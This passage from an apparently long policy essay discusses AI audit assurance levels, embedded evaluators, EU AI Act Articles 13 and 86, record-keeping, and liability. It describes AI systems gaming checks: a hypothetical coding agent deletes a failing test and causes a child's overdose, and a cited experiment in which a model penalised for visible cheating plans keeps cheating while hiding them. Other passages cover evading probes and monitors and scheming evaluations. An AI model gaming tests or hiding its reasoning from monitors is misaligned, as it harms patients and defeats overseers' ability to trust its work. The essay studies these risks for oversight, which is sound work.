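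| Approving the widespread release of a leading model | AAL-2 | Internal evidence, if the safety case depends on the model's aims |
| Concluding that a model has crossed a capability threshold | AAL-1 | One reliable demonstration, checked for cheating |
| Concluding that it has not | AAL-2 | A version that doesn't refuse, and the right to train it |
| Explaining an incident | AAL-2, for the systems involved | Authentic records and the ability to rerun the model |
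| Assigning liability | No fixed level | Documents and reruns that the court can order |

AAL-1 is enough for a limited deployment because most of the risk depends on things the customer can inspect, such as what the agent may pay for and who checks it. For a widespread release, the approver also relies on the developer's monitoring, security and internal testing, which only a broader audit can examine. If the approval rests on a trust argument, no assurance level is enough by itself, because the difficulty is in understanding the model.

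For capability thresholds, concluding that a model can't do a dangerous task requires a higher level of inspection than concluding that it can. An outside team that sees the model complete the task doesn't need to know much about the company. To conclude that the model can't do it, the team needs to know whether the company has a stronger version, better tools or results it hasn't shared.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the value of that information. It drew on a private version of the company's report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Some doubt remained despite this access, because much of the evidence in METR's accompanying assessment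 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to combine it.

An incident investigation needs more depth than an AAL-1 audit but much less breadth than a full AAL-2 audit. Investigators need everything about the systems involved but can ignore most of the rest of the company. They also have to establish that the records are genuine, as the spoofed transcripts in the Hugging Face case showed. If the company might have altered the records, AAL-2 isn't enough. The higher levels aren't feasible yet, so the practical solution is an authority with the power to seize the records.

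A fixed level makes the least sense for liability. A court can order disclosure and punish false testimony, which an auditor can't do. The harm may also have come from a configuration that no audit covered. An AAL-2 report could help a company show that it took reasonable care, but it shouldn't decide the case.

### The access that auditors have now

Outside access to the leading companies expanded quickly in 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. On 12 September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have.

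A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to have no equity in the companies they assess, and says it aims for them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

Access could be much more limited earlier in the year. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report using only the company's internal version of it. For the November assessment, METR had a wide range of internal data. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers advance faster.

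This is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, at least for the subjects METR covered. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know where they are doing so.

METR's October 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, divides future assessments into three parts. The alignment part covers incidents inside the company and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. A fall in incidents could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned in training to hide signs of misalignment. To tell which, evaluators need to know what the company rewarded and which behaviour it trained away, as well as how many incidents occurred.

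In the control part, evaluators assess whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anybody catching them. They can test this by attacking the monitoring themselves. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring at OpenAI and had found several new vulnerabilities. In the last part, evaluators measure how much AI is accelerating the company's progress. None of the three parts requires a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

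*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes a similar case for early and continuing access. It argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from internal use and from weak company procedures, and evaluation awareness can distort their results.

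Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising an evaluation around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. For scheming, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, and these require quite different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor would need |
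|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers | Training tasks, rewards and samples of the model's behaviour during training |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so | Behavioural tests, with internal checks for whether it recognised them |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | Complete logs and a search with a known miss rate |
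| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Trials with planted examples, and evidence that the written reasoning is informative |

The claim about internal use is the easiest to overstate. Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed an incident, so a search that finds nothing doesn't justify saying "never". An auditor could approve a weaker claim, such as "a search that catches 95% of planted attempts found no real ones".

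There is still no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification before the science can support it, because companies don't make standardised safety claims and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. DO-178C works because developers and inspectors share a list of objectives. AI auditors have to help write such a list while they inspect, which is a good reason to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

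More access doesn't automatically make an audit better either. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But working beside those people every day can make an auditor reluctant to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

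Working inside the company might even affect an auditor's test results. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. An embedded auditor should therefore repeat some tests while posing as an ordinary user. According to Krywko, newer models no longer show in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, so reading the chain of thought wouldn't reveal the effect.

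On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Some American states have begun to turn audits into a legal requirement. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarises the laws they enacted in 2026:

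| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Starts a process for setting audit standards, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Directs a state commission to recommend how to license independent auditors |

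Federal arrangements remain voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Until auditors have an accepted standard, each contract will have to specify which claims they will test and what they may see.

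## One minimum standard or several

The four decisions need quite different evidence, but that doesn't settle whether the law should set a separate standard for each. Existing rules also contain elements of a single standard, and combining a single standard with separate ones may work better than either alone.

### The case for one requirement

A single standard is easy to enforce. Inspectors can use one checklist for every company, developers know before training what they will have to produce, and outsiders can compare the results. If each decision has its own standard, someone must first determine which decision a company is making.

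If a widespread release required an AAL-2 audit and a limited trial only AAL-1, companies could exploit the difference. A developer could call a release to two million people a trial, or use the model only inside the company, where no release rule applies. Under a single requirement, the label would not change which audit the developer needed.

The best argument for a single minimum standard is that developers train a model before anyone knows what decisions people will have to make about it. The same model might draft letters for a charity, write hospital software and become the subject of a lawsuit three years later. If the law requires evidence only when a decision arises, developers have little reason to build replay tools or keep records for decisions that may never come. Airliners carry flight recorders on every flight for the same reason, although very few crash.

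However, Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A single requirement would therefore have to cover what information developers keep, what they let inspectors see, and what they publish.

### The case for separate standards

A single minimum standard will be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. Suppose the law allows a company to deploy a system only if the chance of a serious fault is below 1%. One system writes appointment letters, and a faulty version would cost $4 million. Another calculates drug doses, and a faulty version would cost $999 million. Withholding a sound version of either would forgo $1 million. The approval formula gives a limit of 20% for the letters and 0.1% for the doses.

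| System | Chance of a fault | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of withholding | Result of the 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letters | 5% | $0.20 million | $0.95 million | The company must withhold it |
| Drug doses | 0.5% | $5.0 million | $1.0 million | The company may approve it |

The rule gives the wrong answer in both cases. Raising the limit would help with the letters but allow even riskier dosing systems, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

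A single standard could also require explanations that no method can provide. Attribution graphs give a satisfying explanation for only a minority of prompts, and Orgad and colleagues note that many studies of models' mechanisms examine the prediction of a single next word, whereas real use involves long outputs. A law that required an explanation of every output might keep useful models off the market. More likely, developers would submit the model's own explanations, which would appear to satisfy the law whether or not they were accurate.

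Even a correct explanation may not help. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who is trying to fix a fault and learns only that layers 7 and 9 of the network interact.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers every "high-risk" system, from hiring tools to AI in medical devices, but its wording allows the standard to vary between them. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. But the article requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and the provider must include information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable". The provider of a hiring tool might comply by stating how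 accurate the tool is and when its accuracy drops, without describing how the network works.

Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to sell early and avoid major design changes afterwards, which means they can avoid even a uniform rule.

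Article 86 is much narrower. If a bank refuses a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's score, the applicant can ask the bank for an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might answer that the score determined the refusal and that missed payments lowered the score most. It could check the effect of missed payments by changing the payment history and running the system again. The article doesn't mention the model's internals.

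It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The *Article 86* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027. An AlgoSoc essay predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent.

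The model report comes from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that follows the code sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The developer has to explain in the report why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which makes the report close to a safety case with its defeaters.

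The developer also has to describe the model's training, its test results and how testers drew out its abilities. For each relevant test, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples can't establish a failure rate, but they may show that a test was unrealistic, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months. It must also do so if an incident or near miss seriously undermines the justification.

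Under the code, the depth of the evidence depends on the risk. For instance, evaluators should get access to activations "as appropriate". The code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the Act has let the Commission demand information, access to a model or a recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

None of these rules requires a fixed depth of explanation. Article 13 comes closest to a single standard, but only because it uses the word "appropriate", which the provider interprets first. Article 86 and the model report are more precise because each concerns an identifiable decision.

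### A common minimum of records and access

A regulator could require the same records and access for every capable model, then add requirements for each decision. The common minimum might have four parts:

| Part | What the developer keeps or provides | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Exact inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use, with times and version numbers | Establishing what happened |
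| Saved versions | The weights, instructions and settings of each released version, and some versions from during training | Testing the model that caused the harm instead of its successor |
| Replay | Copies of the files and tools the model was using, and software to restart it from a chosen point | Measuring what caused an action |
| Route to white-box access | An agreed procedure for outsiders to test the weights on the developer's computers | Examining activations without months of negotiation |

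Storing a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Maintaining hardware and software that can still run an old model costs more. Logs are harder to keep safely than weights because they can contain private information such as patients' names, so the rule also needs limits on access and a date for deletion.

Developers don't need to store activations, because an investigator can later recompute them almost exactly from the same weights and input. With the weights and an exact log, researchers could even examine an old incident using interpretability tools developed after it happened, whereas an explanation written at the time is limited to the methods available then.

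These arrangements have to be in place before an incident. According to the European Commission's code, relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a company learns of a serious incident. A court order to preserve evidence can't bring back a log the company has already deleted. If a company waits until after an incident to choose which records to keep, it will also know which ones could hurt it. To check that replay works, an inspector could pick a few harmless logs at random each year and ask the developer to rerun them.

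The code covers part of this minimum. Developers must keep certain documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five years. But the ten-year list consists of descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards, so a developer could keep everything on it and still be unable to rerun the model.

A regulator also has to decide which models the minimum covers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they had assumed these obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies. But they also say that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. Keeping records for that many models is feasible, but producing a full model report for each, with outside evaluators,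 would be much harder.

### A coding agent for hospital software

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent to a firm whose software schedules hospital appointments and calculates drug doses. The firm expects the agent to change that software about 2,000 times a year.

Before the sale, the developer has to judge whether the underlying model has crossed its threshold for cyberattacks. Testers train a version not to refuse, give it good tools and ask it to break into a copy of a hospital network. It fails, and further training and checks for sandbagging don't change the result, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. The version on sale refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with attacks, but the developer can't use that as evidence for this conclusion.

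The firm then decides whether to deploy the agent. Specialists examine all 600 changes the agent makes in a trial and find no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or ten dangerous changes a year. The firm also plants 100 dangerous errors in its code, and its ordinary checks catch 90. If the agent's own errors are equally easy to catch, about one a year could reach hospitals. The firm accepts this risk for appointments but not for doses, so it bars the agent from the dosing code. It can make this decision without looking at activations.

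Seven months later, a hospital gives a child 2.2 times the intended dose. The dosing code gets patients' weights from a shared component that the agent was allowed to edit. The agent had changed the component to pass on weights in pounds as if they were kilograms, and had deleted an automatic test when it failed.

The logs and the list of permissions are enough to establish this. To find out why the agent deleted the test, investigators rerun the agent from the version saved just before the deletion. They suspect the cause is the developer's instruction never to finish a task while a test is failing. The agent deletes the test in 100 of 1,000 reruns with this instruction and 40 of 1,000 without it.

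The child's family sues, and its experts use the same reruns. The probability that the instruction caused the deletion is at least (10% − 4%) / 10%, or 60%. That is enough for this part of the case in an American or English civil court. The family still has to prove that the overdose caused the injury. The developer and the firm may also disagree about who should have protected the shared component.

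The 60% figure could mislead the firm when it decides whether to use the agent again. It makes the instruction look like the main problem, but the agent still deletes the test in 4% of reruns without that instruction. Taking away the agent's permission to delete tests would be a better remedy, and wouldn't require explaining the agent's behaviour.

| Decision | Evidence reused | New evidence | A finding that would mislead here |
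|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Test results for the developer's earlier models | Attempted attacks by a version that doesn't refuse | The version on sale refuses most requests for attacks, which helps the firm but doesn't show inability |
| Deployment | The developer's description of the model and its limits | 600 trial changes, 100 planted errors and a list of permissions | The model is below the cyberattack threshold, which doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes |
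| Incident | Logs, permissions and the saved version | Reruns with and without the instruction | The trial found no dangerous errors, but it may not have included a similar situation |
| Liability | Logs and reruns | Medical records, contracts and what each company knew | A tighter permission would have prevented the harm, which doesn't show that anyone was careless |

The developer may still want to know whether the agent internally represented deleting the test as cheating, because the answer would affect how to retrain it. An auditor could investigate this using the saved weights, but the firm could restrict the agent's permissions without waiting for the result.

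### When looking creates liability

If the developer finds signs that the agent knew it was cheating, the family's lawyers can request the record of those findings. A developer that never looks creates no such record, so fear of litigation can discourage companies from using tools that might reveal a fault.

Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring the examination wherever a decision depends on it. Ignorance also helps a company less under strict liability than it does against claims for negligence or punitive damages.

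Companies that sign the European Commission's code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make them more willing to report, but it doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing without creating a gap in liability. Auditors would have to follow established good practice to qualify.

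A safe harbour for AI developers could resemble the one American hospitals already have. Since 2005, federal law has largely kept the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but it doesn't protect patients' medical records. A safe harbour for AI could likewise protect a developer's analysis while leaving the logs, weights and reruns available to the court. It should not protect a company that found a serious danger and ignored it, because the company could then escape responsibility just by having done the analysis.

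Outside testers need protection too. Under the code, developers may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Developers also cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

### Choosing the easier category

Separate standards give companies a reason to choose the category with the lightest requirements. The recitals of the European Union's Omnibus make this easier for "safety components", one type of high-risk system. A system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for assistance, efficiency or convenience. The coding agent would probably fall outside the definition, and the dosing software it helped to write may contain no AI. Articles 13 and 86 would then not help the child's family.

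A better rule would base the category on what a system can change and the worst harm that could follow. In the hospital case, a diagram of the code dependencies would have shown that the shared component affected doses. If the category is unclear, the stricter standard should apply until the company shows that the lighter one is enough.

The code similarly lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model it considers as safe as an earlier one, but only if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer knows of no change that would materially increase the risk. If the earlier model stops counting as safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable model for comparison or meet the full requirements. These conditions are easier to check than a stated purpose. But two models with the same benchmark scores can behave very differently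 when given an impossible task, and the developer may not know of the difference.

### Training against the test

A test can stop being good evidence if the developer trains the model to pass it. Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and trains the model to minimise:

task error + λ × (probe's deception score)

Here λ sets how heavily training penalises a high score. The model can lower the score by becoming less deceptive or by representing deception in a way the probe can't detect, and the formula rewards both equally.

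Suppose the probe had a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate before this training. A clear result would have reduced a 5% chance of a fault to about 0.3%. If the training raises the miss rate to 60%, a clear result reduces the chance only to 3.1%, and nobody can tell from the result itself which miss rate applies.

Experiments suggest this is a realistic concern. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its plans. Activations may be vulnerable too. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues designed attacks that often reduced the share of harmful cases a probe caught from 100% to zero, while still eliciting harmful behaviour 90% of the time. They changed the inputs rather than retraining the model to beat the probe, so their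 result shows only that a model can behave harmfully with activations the probe doesn't flag.

Developers can use one set of tests for training and keep another for the final decision. They also need to disclose which tests they used to choose between versions, because repeatedly picking the version with the best score has an effect similar to training on those tests, though usually weaker. An auditor should then measure the miss rate again, using faults planted in the newly trained model.

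The European Commission's code requires developers to describe the limits of their safeguards in the model report, such as training on bad behaviour that makes later instances harder to detect. It also prohibits developers from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

### Who can judge the results

Regulators may lack the staff to judge this evidence. The drafters' statement on the Future of Life Institute's page calls for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. It recommends the British approach of higher pay, faster hiring and a team that recruits leading researchers directly.

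A common minimum would reduce the need for specialists, because an ordinary inspector can check that a log exists and that a replay works. The regulator would need interpretability experts only for decisions that depend on a model's internals. Brundage and colleagues would leave much of the technical work to private auditors, overseen by a body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. That body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it would need some experts of its own to recognise poor work.

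A regulator can also test a method without understanding how it works. It could hire a contractor to make ten copies of a model, flip a coin for each copy to decide whether to plant a fault in it, and ask the developer to identify the faulty copies. A developer that guesses would have only about one chance in 1,000 of getting all ten right. An inspector with no training in interpretability could mark the answers.
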